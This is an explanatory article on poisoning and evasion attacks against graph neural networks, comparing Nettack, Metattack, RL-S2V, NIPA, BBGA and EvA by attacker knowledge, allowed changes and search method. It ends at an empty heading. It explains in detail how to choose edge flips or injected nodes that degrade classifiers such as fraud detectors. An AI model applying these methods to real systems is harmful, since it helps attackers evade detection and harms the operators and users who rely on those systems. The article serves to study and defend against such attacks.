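# Gradient-Based and Black-Box Poisoning Attacks on Graphs: What Each Assumes and Where Gradients Fall Short

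## What is graph poisoning, and why is it hard to optimise?

Graph poisoning is the alteration of a graph before someone trains a machine-learning model on it, to make the trained model err. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people joined by friendships, accounts by payments, or papers by citations. The models at risk are mostly graph neural networks (GNNs), which predict something about a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li et al., 2020) gives the example of credit scoring, where fraudsters can fake connections to several high-credit customers to evade the fraud detector.

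In 2018 Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann presented what they called the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Some later attacks differentiate through a model to find the most harmful edges, while others use reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or the structure of the graph instead of gradients. All of them approximate a solution to the same optimisation problem, which is impossible to solve exactly on any graph of realistic size.

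### Node classification on a citation network

Most of the research concerns node classification on a partly labelled graph, and the standard example is a citation network called Cora. It holds 2,708 machine-learning papers, sorted by topic into seven classes that include neural networks, reinforcement learning and theory. *Graph Signal Processing* (2020) describes each paper as having a feature vector that indicates which of a set of selected keywords it contains, with edges that come from citations. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model the keywords and citations of every paper but the topics of only 20 papers per class, and the task was to infer the missing topics.

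Their graph convolutional network (GCN), in its two-layer form, computes

Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) · W⁽¹⁾ )

X is the feature matrix, with one row per node. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself and gives Ã = A + I. D̃ is the diagonal matrix of the node degrees dᵢ in Ã. The normalised matrix Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) gives an edge between nodes i and j the weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ). W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ are the weights that training adjusts, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each row of scores into class probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes, which is the negative sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to their true classes.

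Each multiplication by Â mixes a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so two multiplications bring in everything up to two links away. More generally, k rounds of aggregation reach k hops (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). The predictions depend heavily on this mixing. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reaches about 80% accuracy, compared with about 56% for a two-layer network that ignores the edges.

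A graph of four papers shows how an attacker can exploit this. Its edges are 1–2 and 3–4, and its two features count theory keywords and neural-network keywords. Paper 1 has one theory keyword, paper 2 has none of either kind, and paper 3 has four neural-network keywords. Both weight matrices are the identity, and ReLU changes nothing because no number is negative. With self-links counted, papers 1 and 2 each have degree 2, and paper 1 scores 0.5 for theory and 0 for neural networks. Softmax turns these scores into a 62% probability of theory.

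Adding the edge 2–3 raises the degrees of papers 2 and 3 to 3. Paper 1's own keyword now has a weight of 5/12, and each keyword of paper 3 reaches paper 1 through paper 2 with a weight of 1/(3√6), or about 0.136. The scores for paper 1 become 0.417 for theory and 4 × 0.136 = 0.544 for neural networks. The prediction flips to neural networks, with a predicted probability of 53%, even though paper 1's keywords and citations have not changed.

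### Kinds of attack

This example is an evasion attack because the attacker changes the input of a model that is already trained, so the weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model is trained, so the learned weights depend on the altered graph.

An experiment in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) shows how much this matters. The attack poisoned Cora-ML, a different citation network from Cora, by changing 25% of its edges. Weights trained on the clean graph reached 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph reached only 52% on the clean one, so the harm was in the weights. The attack chose these edges for the damage they do after retraining, so the result doesn't show that a GCN is robust to evasion. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler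 and Günnemann, 2023) instead chose edges against fixed weights, and cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 78% to 41% with a budget of 5% of the edges.

Attacks also differ in scope. A targeted attack is directed at particular nodes, often just one, while an untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole test set. Targeted attacks can be direct, changing the target's own edges or features, or indirect, working through other nodes as in the four-paper example. Zügner and colleagues call the indirect kind an influencer attack.

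Attacks also differ in what they change. Most of the literature studies edge flips, which add an absent edge or delete a present one. Other attacks alter node features or training labels. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang et al., 2019) argues that flipping edges between existing members of a social network is rarely feasible, since the attacker would have to break into their accounts or the database, or persuade the members to make the change. It proposes node injection instead, in which the attacker adds fake nodes with fake labels and links them to real ones, leaving every existing edge alone. The objection is strong for social networks, although node injection still needs real members who agree to link to fake profiles.

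### Transductive and inductive learning

Learning on Cora, as Kipf and Welling use it, is transductive. The test nodes are in the training graph with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. In inductive learning, the test nodes are added to the graph after training.

Zügner and colleagues argue that evasion makes little sense in the transductive setting, because the operator will train on the graph that the attacker has altered. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) studies evasion and therefore requires inductive training. Much work has nevertheless tested evasion transductively, and Gosch, Geisler and colleagues prove in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that this setting has a trivial solution. A defender who has trained on the clean graph can store it and, at test time, use the stored copy in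 place of whatever graph arrives. This gives perfect robustness with no loss of accuracy, though the model has learned nothing about resisting attacks. It does not help against poisoning if the defender has only ever had the altered graph.

For poisoning, the setting governs how much harm an attack can do. Erdogan and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on a GCN with a budget of 5% of the edges:

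| Dataset and setting | Clean accuracy | After evasion | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, transductive | 78% | 41% | 46% |
| Cora, inductive | 75% | 42% | 68% |
| CiteSeer, transductive | 68% | 41% | 40% |
| CiteSeer, inductive | 67% | 41% | 62% |

Evasion works about equally well whether or not the test nodes are in the training graph. Poisoning makes the GCN lose 32 points on Cora when they are (the transductive setting), but only 7 when they are not (the inductive setting). This is probably because a transductive poisoner can rewire the edges around the test nodes as well as skew the weights, whereas an inductive poisoner has to rely mostly on the weights. This explanation does not fit perfectly with the weight-swapping experiment on Cora-ML, where bad weights alone did great damage, but that experiment used a different attack that changed five times the share of edges.

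Scarce labels make poisoning more effective. On PubMed, a network of 19,717 papers, only 60 of them labelled, poisoning reduced the GCN's accuracy to 12%, while evasion reduced it to 41%. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the difference to the poisoner's ability to disrupt how information flows across the graph during training.

### The bilevel problem

Zügner and Günnemann write the poisoner's task as a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of a second one:

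minimise over Ĝ ∈ Φ(G):  L_atk( f_θ\*(Ĝ) )

subject to  θ\* = argmin over θ of L_train( f_θ(Ĝ) )

Here G = (A, X) is the clean graph, Ĝ is the altered graph, and Φ(G) is the set of altered graphs that the rules of the attack allow. The model f has weights θ, which for the two-layer GCN are W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾. L_train is the training loss on the labelled nodes, and θ\* are the weights that minimise it on the altered graph. L_atk is the attacker's loss, which is low when the victim (the model under attack) does badly. The attacker picks a graph, training finds the best weights for that graph, and the damage can be measured only after that. Jin and colleagues point out that the same formula describes evasion if the clean G replaces Ĝ in the second line.

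An untargeted attacker wants errors on the test nodes but does not have their labels, so L_atk has to stand in for the test loss. One option is to set L_atk = −L_train, because a model with a high training error will probably generalise badly too. Another is to train a separate model, use it to guess the missing labels, and maximise the victim's loss against those guesses. For a single target, Zügner and colleagues maximise the gap in log-probability between the best wrong class and the original one. Sun and colleagues keep the two-level problem for node injection, but their attacker chooses fake edges and fake labels, and its objective is the number of misclassified nodes.

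### Budgets and unnoticeable changes

Without a limit on the changes, the attacker could replace the whole graph. A budget Δ, the largest number of changes allowed, therefore limits the set Φ(G). For edge flips on an undirected graph, the constraint is ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ, where A′ is the altered adjacency matrix and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that differ. The factor of 2 is needed because each edge occupies two entries.

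One must check what percentage budgets are percentages of before comparing them across papers. Researchers use different conventions, and the difference can double the apparent budget. The largest connected component of Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so 5% is 399 flips. Gosch and colleagues put 5% at 798 changes, which is the figure obtained by counting every edge in both directions. In their experiments, they use a third convention and take the percentage relative to the degrees of the attacked nodes.

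A budget alone does not keep an attack inconspicuous. People cannot check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye as they can a picture, so Zügner and colleagues use a statistical test of the degree distribution. They fit one power law to the node degrees before the attack, another to those after it and a third to both together, then compute a ratio statistic Λ from the three likelihoods. They allow a flip only while Λ stays below about 0.004, which is strict because two samples drawn from the same power law would exceed that value 95% of the time. For feature changes, they also forbid giving a node words that do not plausibly occur together with the words it already has.

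Zügner and Günnemann adopt the degree test and also forbid any flip that leaves a node without edges. They find that the test barely reduces the damage, and conclude that attackers should always respect it. The result could equally mean that the test rules out few of the changes that matter. Gosch and colleagues argue this for budgets that cover the whole graph. Most nodes of Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, so an attack allowed hundreds of flips can rewire a node's entire neighbourhood. They cite earlier work with generative graph models in which making more edge changes than a node's degree mostly altered the node's meaning, in which case the model's new answer may not be a mistake. They therefore add a second, local budget for each node, usually half its degree.

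### Why exact search is hopeless

Edges are discrete (either present or absent), so an attack cannot change one by a small amount and, strictly speaking, has no derivative to follow. Gradient-based attacks get round this by relaxation, which treats each edge as a number between 0 and 1 during the calculation, but they must still return a graph of whole edges.

The discrete problem has a very large search space. The 2,810 nodes in the largest component of Cora-ML form 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. The number of ways to choose 399 flips has more than 1,700 digits. The degree test and the ban on isolated nodes rule out some of these combinations, but far too many remain to enumerate.

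Instead of searching over combinations of flips, an attacker could choose one flip at a time, always taking the most harmful. But because the problem is bilevel, the exact effect of a flip is known only after retraining the model on the graph that contains it. The first choice alone would take 3,946,645 training runs, or about 46 days at an assumed one second per run, and all 399 choices would take about 50 years. This estimate is low, because training starts from random weights and a single run gives a noisy score. Zügner and Günnemann train each victim ten times just to evaluate each finished attack. Choosing flips one at a time also doesn't guarantee the best attack, because edges interact. *EvA* (2025), which proposes an evolutionary attack, illustrates that flipping edges jointly can affect the loss differently from flipping them one by one.

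Practical attacks therefore work with estimates. Zügner and colleagues train a simplified model once, on the clean graph, and score flips while keeping its weights fixed. Zügner and Günnemann differentiate through training to get a meta-gradient, which scores every pair of nodes at once.

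## Does a gradient-based attack need access to the victim model?

A gradient-based attack needs a differentiable model, but that model does not have to be the victim. The attacker can train a stand-in, called a surrogate, and follow its gradients. Zügner and Günnemann's meta-gradient attack, usually called Metattack, works this way. They assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, weights or outputs, but has the whole graph, the features of every node and the labels of the training nodes, which is everything the victim learns from.

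### Where the gradient comes from

The most direct way to get gradients is from the victim model itself. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li et al., 2018) describes an attack that does this, called GradArgmax. It multiplies the message between every pair of nodes u and v by a coefficient α_uv, which is 1 where an edge exists and 0 where none does. This leaves the model's output unchanged but gives the loss a derivative with respect to every coefficient, even where there is no edge. A positive derivative at an absent edge suggests that adding the edge will raise the victim's loss, and a negative derivative at an existing edge suggests that deleting it will. GradArgmax greedily flips the edges with the largest derivatives until the budget runs out. Computing these derivatives requires the victim's weights, so the attacker must have the model.

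Metattack replaces the victim with a surrogate, softmax(ÂÂXW), which is the two-layer GCN without its ReLU and with its two weight matrices merged into a single matrix W. Nettack, the targeted attack by Zügner and colleagues, uses the same surrogate. In both attacks, the attacker trains W on the known labels and alters the graph to harm the surrogate. The operator then trains the victim on the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues note that this procedure already tests transfer, because the search never uses the victim.

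Choosing a surrogate still involves a guess about the victim. The linear model mixes information over two hops exactly as a two-layer GCN does, so the attacker loses little by not knowing the architecture if the victim is a GCN. Victims of a different design are a harder test, and both Nettack and Metattack also damaged unsupervised node embeddings, which learn a vector for each node without labels. This is better evidence that the surrogate need not closely resemble the victim.

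Some later researchers are less confident that attacks transfer from a surrogate to the victim. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, warn that the two models may separate the classes in different places, which would limit transfer. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, make a similar point about models with different priors. Both papers raise the problem to motivate attacks that use the victim's outputs directly, and their general warnings do not establish how much less damage an attack does when it relies on a given surrogate.

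Full knowledge of the data is a strong assumption too. Zügner and colleagues defend it as a worst case, which is the right case for assessing how vulnerable a model is. They also report that Nettack still succeeds when the attacker sees only part of the graph.

*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Zhan and Pei, 2021) presents an attack, BBGA, that also does without the true labels. The attacker has the graph and the features but no list of training nodes, and makes no queries. The attacker groups the nodes by spectral clustering, a standard method, and trains the surrogate as if the group numbers were classes. The search then follows meta-gradients through this surrogate, much as in Metattack. Because an untargeted attack does not depend on what the classes are called, a rough division into similar nodes may be enough to find edges that mix the groups up.

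GradArgmax, Metattack and BBGA all follow gradients, but GradArgmax requires the victim's weights, Metattack requires the training labels, and BBGA requires neither. An attack's use of gradients is therefore a poor guide to the access it requires.

### Three questions to ask of any attack

A description of an attack is clearer if it states separately what the attacker knows, what the attacker is allowed to change, and what guides the search.

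An attacker's knowledge can include the graph, the node features, the training labels, and the victim's architecture, weights and outputs. An attacker may know any of these without the others. For example, someone running a few fake accounts might see much of a social network's friendship graph but know nothing about the model that runs on it.

Some attacks also restrict which nodes and edges can change, which can leave far fewer options than a budget of edge flips suggests. Nettack limits changes to a chosen set of attacker nodes. Dai and colleagues' "small modification" rule allows only a few flips, each between nodes that are already close together in the graph, on the grounds that befriending someone with no mutual friends looks suspicious. BBGA cannot connect two nodes whose features overlap too little. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and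 Mei, 2020) lets the attacker alter the features of only 1% of the nodes (27 on Cora) and excludes the best-connected nodes because celebrity accounts are hard to hijack.

Four kinds of guide appear in the attacks below:

- A gradient estimates how the loss would respond to a small change in an edge or a feature.
- A score comes from applying a candidate change and computing the result, with no derivative. Nettack scores edge flips by recomputing the surrogate's output for the target node. It uses gradients only for features, where they are exact because the surrogate is linear in the features once the attacker has fixed the wrong class to aim for.
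- A reward is the number that a reinforcement-learning program receives after it acts, and from which it learns which actions pay off. Dai and colleagues' main attack, RL-S2V, and the node-injection attack of Sun and colleagues, called NIPA, both learn from rewards.
- A structural rule ranks nodes or edges by their position in the graph. Ma and colleagues rank nodes by how strongly random walks from the rest of the graph lead to them.

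The evolutionary attack in *EvA* is score-based, since it ranks whole lists of edge flips by a model's accuracy after the flips.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may change | What guides the search | Poisoning or evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Graph, features, training labels | Edges and features | Score from a surrogate for edges, its gradient for features | Both |
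| Metattack | Graph, features, training labels | Edges | Meta-gradient through a surrogate | Poisoning |
| RL-S2V | Graph, features, victim's outputs | Edges | Reward from the victim | Evasion |
| NIPA | Graph, features, training labels | New nodes, with their edges and labels | Reward from the attacker's own classifier | Poisoning |
| BBGA | Graph, features | Edges | Meta-gradient through a surrogate trained on clusters | Poisoning |
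| Random-walk attack of Ma and colleagues | Graph, and roughly which features matter | Features of a few nodes | Structural rule for choosing the nodes | Evasion |
| EvA | Graph, a model's predictions, labels for measuring accuracy | Edges | Score: the model's accuracy | Evasion with fixed weights, poisoning with retraining |

EvA can measure accuracy on any model that returns predictions, either the victim or a surrogate. If the model's weights stay fixed, the search optimises an evasion attack. Optimising for poisoning would require retraining the model for every candidate.

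The random-walk attack chooses its nodes without any model. Its formula includes the number of layers in the victim, but Ma and colleagues set that number to four and still lowered the accuracy of victims with two and seven layers. However, their experiments used the victim's gradients, averaged over all nodes, to pick which 2% of the chosen nodes' features to alter and in which direction. They argue that a real attacker would know this from familiarity with the subject, as someone attacking a spam filter knows which words look like spam. That is plausible, but the accuracy losses they report still depend on information from inside the model.

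### White-box, gray-box and black-box

Researchers usually sort attackers into three categories by what they know. As Jin and colleagues define them, a white-box attacker knows all of the model's parameters, the training input and the labels. A gray-box attacker knows only part of this, for instance the training labels but not the parameters. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels, but can see the graph and the features and can query the model for scores or labels.

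The definitions are reasonable, but the survey that gives them does not apply them consistently. Its table of attacks lists Nettack, Metattack and NIPA as gray-box and RL-S2V as black-box, while its discussion of black-box attacks includes NIPA. In that discussion, the black-box attacker also cannot see the predicted probabilities, although the definition allows it.

Ma and colleagues count NIPA as gray-box, while Kohli and Sikdar call it white-box and present Nettack as an example of methods that assume full access to the model's parameters and gradients. Neither of Kohli and Sikdar's descriptions fits the original papers. Nettack uses the weights and gradients of a surrogate that the attacker trained. Sun and colleagues state that NIPA's reward comes from a simulated classifier of the attacker's own design, not the one on which they measure the final damage. Their experiments use a GCN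 as the victim, and the attacker may well simulate the same architecture. This would give the attacker a good guess at the victim's architecture, but not its weights, so gray-box is the better label by Jin and colleagues' definitions.

A gradient-based attack doesn't necessarily need access to the victim model. BBGA uses gradients, but Zhan and Pei call it a black-box attack, and it fits Jin and colleagues' definition because it uses neither the victim's parameters nor the training labels. Lan and Yuan give a good general rule that a gradient attack is white-box if it differentiates through the victim and transfer-based black-box if it differentiates through a surrogate. But their rule would also make Metattack black-box, while Zhan and Pei call it grey-box because it uses the training labels.

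A more serious problem with labels like "black-box" is that attacks require different kinds of knowledge, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from more knowledge to less. Metattack requires the training labels but no output from the victim model. Kohli and Sikdar's own attack, which they call black-box, injects nodes at test time and requires the victim's output for every node but no training labels. An attacker who can carry out one of these attacks may therefore be unable to carry out the other. Listing what the attacker has is safer than relying on the label.

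### What a query returns

A query is one request to the victim model for its output on a given graph. Dai and colleagues distinguish victims that return their confidence in each class from victims that return only the predicted class, which is less informative.

Suppose that paper 3 in the previous section's four-paper graph has three neural-network keywords instead of four. Adding the edge 2–3 then gives paper 1 a score of 0.417 for theory and 3 × 0.136 = 0.408 for neural networks. The predicted probability of theory falls from 62% to 50.2%, so the prediction is still theory. An attacker who sees the probabilities learns that the edge almost changed the prediction and that one more small change should be enough, but one who sees only the predicted class cannot tell this edge from a useless one.

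The rewards in these attacks depend on what the victim returns. With labels only, RL-S2V receives +1 if the victim misclassifies the target after the last permitted flip, −1 otherwise, and no reward for earlier steps. With confidence scores, the reward can be based on the victim's loss. Lan and Yuan's attack injects a node near its target and uses the change in cross-entropy after each action as the reward. In the example above, the cross-entropy for theory rises from 0.47 to 0.69, so the edge 2–3 would receive a reward of about 0.22 even though the prediction did not change. Lan and Yuan measure the loss against the victim's own first prediction, so the attacker does not need the true label either.

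It also matters how many queries the attacker can make and which graphs or nodes they can cover. Lan and Yuan assume a limited number of queries. Kohli and Sikdar need only one, made before any change, and use the node outputs to compute how to connect the new nodes. Dai and colleagues also consider an attacker who may query the victim about some graphs or nodes but must attack others. RL-S2V can do this because it learns one general policy from many examples and can apply it to new ones without querying the victim again.

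Attackers who can't query the victim model need other information. Nettack, Metattack and NIPA use the training labels, while BBGA and the random-walk attack rely mainly on the graph and features. An attacker without queries is therefore not necessarily the weakest possible attacker. Depending on the system, training labels may be far harder or far easier to obtain than a few predictions from a public service.

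### Why a query means more in poisoning

In an evasion attack, the victim's weights are fixed, so the attacker can change an edge and directly measure the effect by querying the victim on the altered graph. The attacker can then try another edge.

A poisoning attacker can't measure an attack's effect by querying the victim model before it is retrained. Let θ(G) be the weights the victim learns from the clean graph G. If the attacker changes G to Ĝ and queries the victim immediately, the output comes from applying the weights θ(G) to Ĝ, which is the result of an evasion attack. The effect of poisoning depends on θ(Ĝ), the weights learned from the changed graph, and these don't exist until the operator retrains the model.

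Querying the victim before it retrains can greatly underestimate the damage from poisoning. In Zügner and Günnemann's weight-swapping experiment, a poisoner who did this would have seen accuracy drop by two points and might have given up, although retraining on the poisoned graph severely damaged the weights.

Each round of correct feedback therefore requires one training run of the victim, at a time the operator chooses. If a platform retrained its model once a week, an attacker who wanted feedback after each of 399 flips would wait more than seven years. The rest of the graph would also keep changing, making each flip's effect harder to measure. Each trial also leaves fake edges in the real graph, where the operator could find them.

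Poisoning attacks avoid this by retraining their own model. Metattack differentiates through the training of its surrogate, and NIPA trains a simulated classifier on the poisoned graph to obtain each reward. This is why RL-S2V, the only attack in the table that must learn from the victim's responses, is an evasion attack, while Nettack, Metattack, NIPA and BBGA can all poison a graph without querying the victim.

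Queries can still help a poisoner who lacks training labels. The attacker could query the victim once, before changing the graph, and train a surrogate on the predicted classes. These predictions are valid for the clean graph, so the victim would not need retraining. The attacker would then be in much the same position as in Metattack, but with somewhat noisier labels.

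## How can an attacker take a gradient through training?

Nettack and Metattack both avoid retraining a surrogate for every candidate flip. Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, while Metattack differentiates through one training run for each flip it makes. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that changes all the edges by fractions at once, then converts the result to whole edges.

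Researchers still use these attacks as standard tests. *RGDM* (2026) tests its proposed defence against all three, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes Nettack in its comparison of attacks.

### Nettack: fixed weights

Nettack attacks one target node at a time, using the weight matrix W that the linear surrogate learned from the clean graph. For a target node v that originally belonged to class c_old, it tries to maximise the margin

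L_s = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW]_vc − [Â²XW]_vc_old

This margin is the surrogate's score for the highest-scoring wrong class minus its score for the original class. Softmax is missing because it cancels out of the difference between two log-probabilities. A positive margin means the surrogate misclassifies the target.

At each step, Nettack calculates the margin each permitted change would produce, makes the best change, and repeats on the altered graph. In the four-paper graph from earlier, paper 1 starts with a margin of −0.5. Suppose paper 4 has no keywords. Adding the edge 2–3 raises the margin to 0.13, while adding 1–3 raises it to 0.5, the highest value among the six possible flips, so Nettack would add 1–3. An attacker who controls only paper 2 would add 2–3 instead.

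These scores are exact for the surrogate and quick to calculate. Changing an edge doesn't change W or X, so Nettack only needs to update the target's row of Â², whose entries are zero for all nodes more than two hops away. Zügner and colleagues prove a formula that gives each new entry of Â² in constant time, so Nettack never has to multiply the whole matrix again.

Because W stays fixed, the scores don't account for how a change affects training. Zügner and colleagues acknowledge in a 2019 summary that this makes the optimisation easier than the true bilevel problem.

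The shortcut works very well for single targets. Zügner and colleagues chose 40 nodes per data split that the surrogate classified correctly, and allowed each attack a budget of the target's degree plus two. On Cora-ML, a GCN retrained on the poisoned graph classified 1% of the targets correctly, compared with 90% without an attack. On CiteSeer, another citation network, the figure fell from 88% to 2%. Indirect attacks through five of the target's neighbours were much weaker, leaving 67% of the targets on Cora-ML correctly classified.

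The budget helps explain why the direct attacks succeed. An attacker can make five changes to a paper with three links, which is enough to delete all its links and add two new ones. Such thorough rewiring will probably mislead most models that rely on the node's neighbours, even if their weights differ somewhat from the surrogate's. Indirect attacks cannot rewire the target this way, and they required the attacker to see about 75% of the graph around it, whereas direct attacks still worked with only 10%.

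Nettack is poorly suited to lowering accuracy across a whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann tried this by picking a random unlabelled node for each flip and letting Nettack change any edge in the graph to attack that node. The run finished on CiteSeer but had not finished on Cora-ML after three days.

### Metattack step by step

Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that stays fixed during training but affects its outcome. Researchers already knew how to differentiate through training to improve hyperparameters. Zügner and Günnemann use the same method to make the trained model worse. In its self-training version, the attack proceeds as follows:

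1. Train the linear surrogate on the clean graph and record its predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start the surrogate again from random weights W₀ and train it for T steps on the current graph.
3. Calculate the derivative of the loss after training with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. This is the meta-gradient.
4. Turn the derivatives into scores by reversing their sign wherever an edge already exists.
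5. Flip the pair of nodes with the highest score, skipping any flip that the degree test or the ban on isolated nodes rules out.
6. Return to step 2 with the altered graph, until the budget runs out.

Plain gradient descent with learning rate α updates the weights by

W_{t+1} = W_t − α ∇_W L_train(W_t, A)

Each update uses the graph A, so the final weights W_T depend on A through all T steps. Unrolling means writing these steps out as one long formula and applying the chain rule to the whole of it. If L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise (the negative of L_atk in the bilevel problem), the meta-gradient is

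dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂W_T) · (dW_T/dA)

The term ∂L/∂A is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions, with the trained weights held fixed. The product is the effect that comes through training, because a different edge would have led to different weights. The derivative of the weights builds up one step at a time:

dW_{t+1}/dA = dW_t/dA − α [ ∂²L_train/∂A∂W + (∂²L_train/∂W²) · (dW_t/dA) ]

The matrix dW_t/dA starts at zero because the random starting weights do not depend on the graph. The mixed second derivative measures how an edge changes the current training step, and the other term in the brackets carries forward the changes from earlier steps. In practice, automatic differentiation works backwards from the final loss and obtains the same result without building this very large matrix, but it needs the weights from every step, which adds to the attack's memory use.

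As in GradArgmax, a positive derivative favours adding an absent edge and a negative one favours deleting an existing edge. If g_uv is the meta-gradient for nodes u and v, the score is therefore

S(u, v) = g_uv · (1 − 2a_uv)

where a_uv is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it does not. Suppose that an absent edge has a meta-gradient of 0.3 and an existing one has −0.4. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so Metattack deletes the existing edge. An existing edge with a meta-gradient of 0.5 would score −0.5, since deleting it should help the victim.

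Metattack makes one flip, then retrains the surrogate and computes a new meta-gradient. Updating the whole matrix by ordinary gradient descent would produce a dense graph of fractional edges, which is hard to store and isn't a valid attack. Because each flip needs its own training run, poisoning 5% of Cora-ML's edges takes 399 runs. At the one second per run assumed earlier, the training would take less than seven minutes, compared with about 50 years for testing every flip. Differentiating through each run takes additional time. Metattack is faster because it uses the meta-gradient to estimate each flip's effect instead of measuring it, and these estimates can be wrong.

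### Which loss should the attacker raise?

Metattack has two versions, one for each of the untargeted attacker's losses described earlier. Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled training nodes. It can miss harmful graphs for which the training loss is low but the test error is high, as in overfitting.

Meta-Self raises the loss on the unlabelled nodes, computed against the labels that the surrogate predicted on the clean graph. It uses these labels only to measure the damage, and the surrogate still trains on the true labels of the training nodes, as the victim will.

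Some of the predicted labels are wrong. A GCN misclassifies about one unlabelled node in six on clean Cora-ML, and the surrogate probably has a similar error rate. These errors seem to weaken the attack only a little. Zügner and Günnemann also ran the attack with the true labels of all nodes. At a budget of 5%, this did slightly more damage than Meta-Self on average across datasets and victims, but less on Cora-ML with a GCN as the victim.

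### What the first-order approximation leaves out

Second derivatives take a lot of compute, so an attacker can instead train the surrogate on the current graph and treat its final weights as constants. This first-order approximation keeps ∂L/∂A and drops the product that contains dW_T/dA. Unlike Nettack, it uses weights trained on the poisoned graph, but it ignores how the next flip would change them.

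Treating the trained weights as fixed misses part of the gradient, as a model with one weight shows. Let a be the strength of an edge, w the weight and p = a·w the prediction, and let the training target be 1. With the loss ½(p − 1)² and a starting weight of 0, the gradient with respect to w is −a, so one step at rate 0.5 gives w = 0.5a. The prediction after training is then p = 0.5a², and its derivative with respect to a is 1 at a = 1. Holding w fixed at 0.5 gives half that derivative, because it includes the direct effect of a stronger edge on the prediction but omits the larger training step that the edge also causes.

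More training can make this gap much larger. After ten steps, the full derivative of p at a = 1 is about 0.02, while the derivative with w held fixed is almost 1. Training now compensates for changes in the edge. If the edge is slightly weaker, w ends up slightly larger and the prediction hardly changes. An attacker who holds w fixed would wrongly conclude that a small change to this edge matters a great deal.

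The effect of dropping the product also depends on the attacker's loss. If the attacker raises the training loss itself and training has fully converged, the product is zero, because the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero at a minimum. Meta-Self computes the loss on nodes outside the training set, so the product is generally nonzero even after full convergence.

In Zügner and Günnemann's experiments, changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges with the approximation raised a GCN's misclassification rate only from 16.6% to 17.2%, while Meta-Self raised it to 24.5%. The approximation also did worse than DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), a simple baseline that randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between classes.

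They also tested a heuristic that adds up the ordinary gradients from all T training steps, treating the weights as constants at each one. It needs no second derivatives and doesn't have to store the weights. With the training loss, this heuristic raised the GCN's error to 21.8% on Cora-ML and 31.9% on CiteSeer, compared with 22.0% and 30.3% for Meta-Train. Much of the useful information may therefore lie in how edges affect the loss early in training, which the first-order approximation leaves out because it uses only the final weights.

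### How much damage did Metattack do?

Metattack was the first poisoning attack designed to lower a GNN's accuracy across a whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann tested it on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs (a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes). They labelled 10% of the nodes and used the other 90% to measure the damage. The surrogate trained for 100 steps per flip, using gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. They repeated each attack on five random splits and trained each victim ten times on every poisoned graph.

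With a budget of 5% of the edges, the GCN misclassified these shares of the unlabelled nodes:

| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| First-order approximation | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Metattack with all true labels | 21.0% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

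Meta-Self did the most damage of the attacks that a real attacker could carry out. Zügner and Günnemann report that changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML raised the misclassification rate by 48% in relative terms, or about 8 percentage points. The effect is clear, but the victim model still classifies about three in four nodes correctly. Erdogan and colleagues later ran a poisoning attack on Cora that also changed 5% of the edges and lowered a GCN's accuracy by 32 percentage points, though the dataset and setup were different.

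The attack's effect depends heavily on the budget. With 1% of the edges, Meta-Self raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 17.0%, which is within the uncertainty of the clean result. With 10%, it raised the error to 34.5%. Which loss works better depends on the dataset. Meta-Train raised the error more at that budget on Cora-ML, to 37.3%, but on CiteSeer the error was 38.6% with Meta-Self and 31.8% with Meta-Train.

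Training the surrogate for longer inside the attack doesn't reliably help either. When Zügner and Günnemann cut the surrogate's training from 100 steps to 10, Meta-Self's result at the 5% budget rose from 24.5% to 29.7% on Cora-ML and fell from 34.6% to 29.9% on CiteSeer. The longer run presumably imitates the victim's training more closely, so accuracy of imitation alone doesn't easily explain the Cora-ML result.

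#### Transfer to other models

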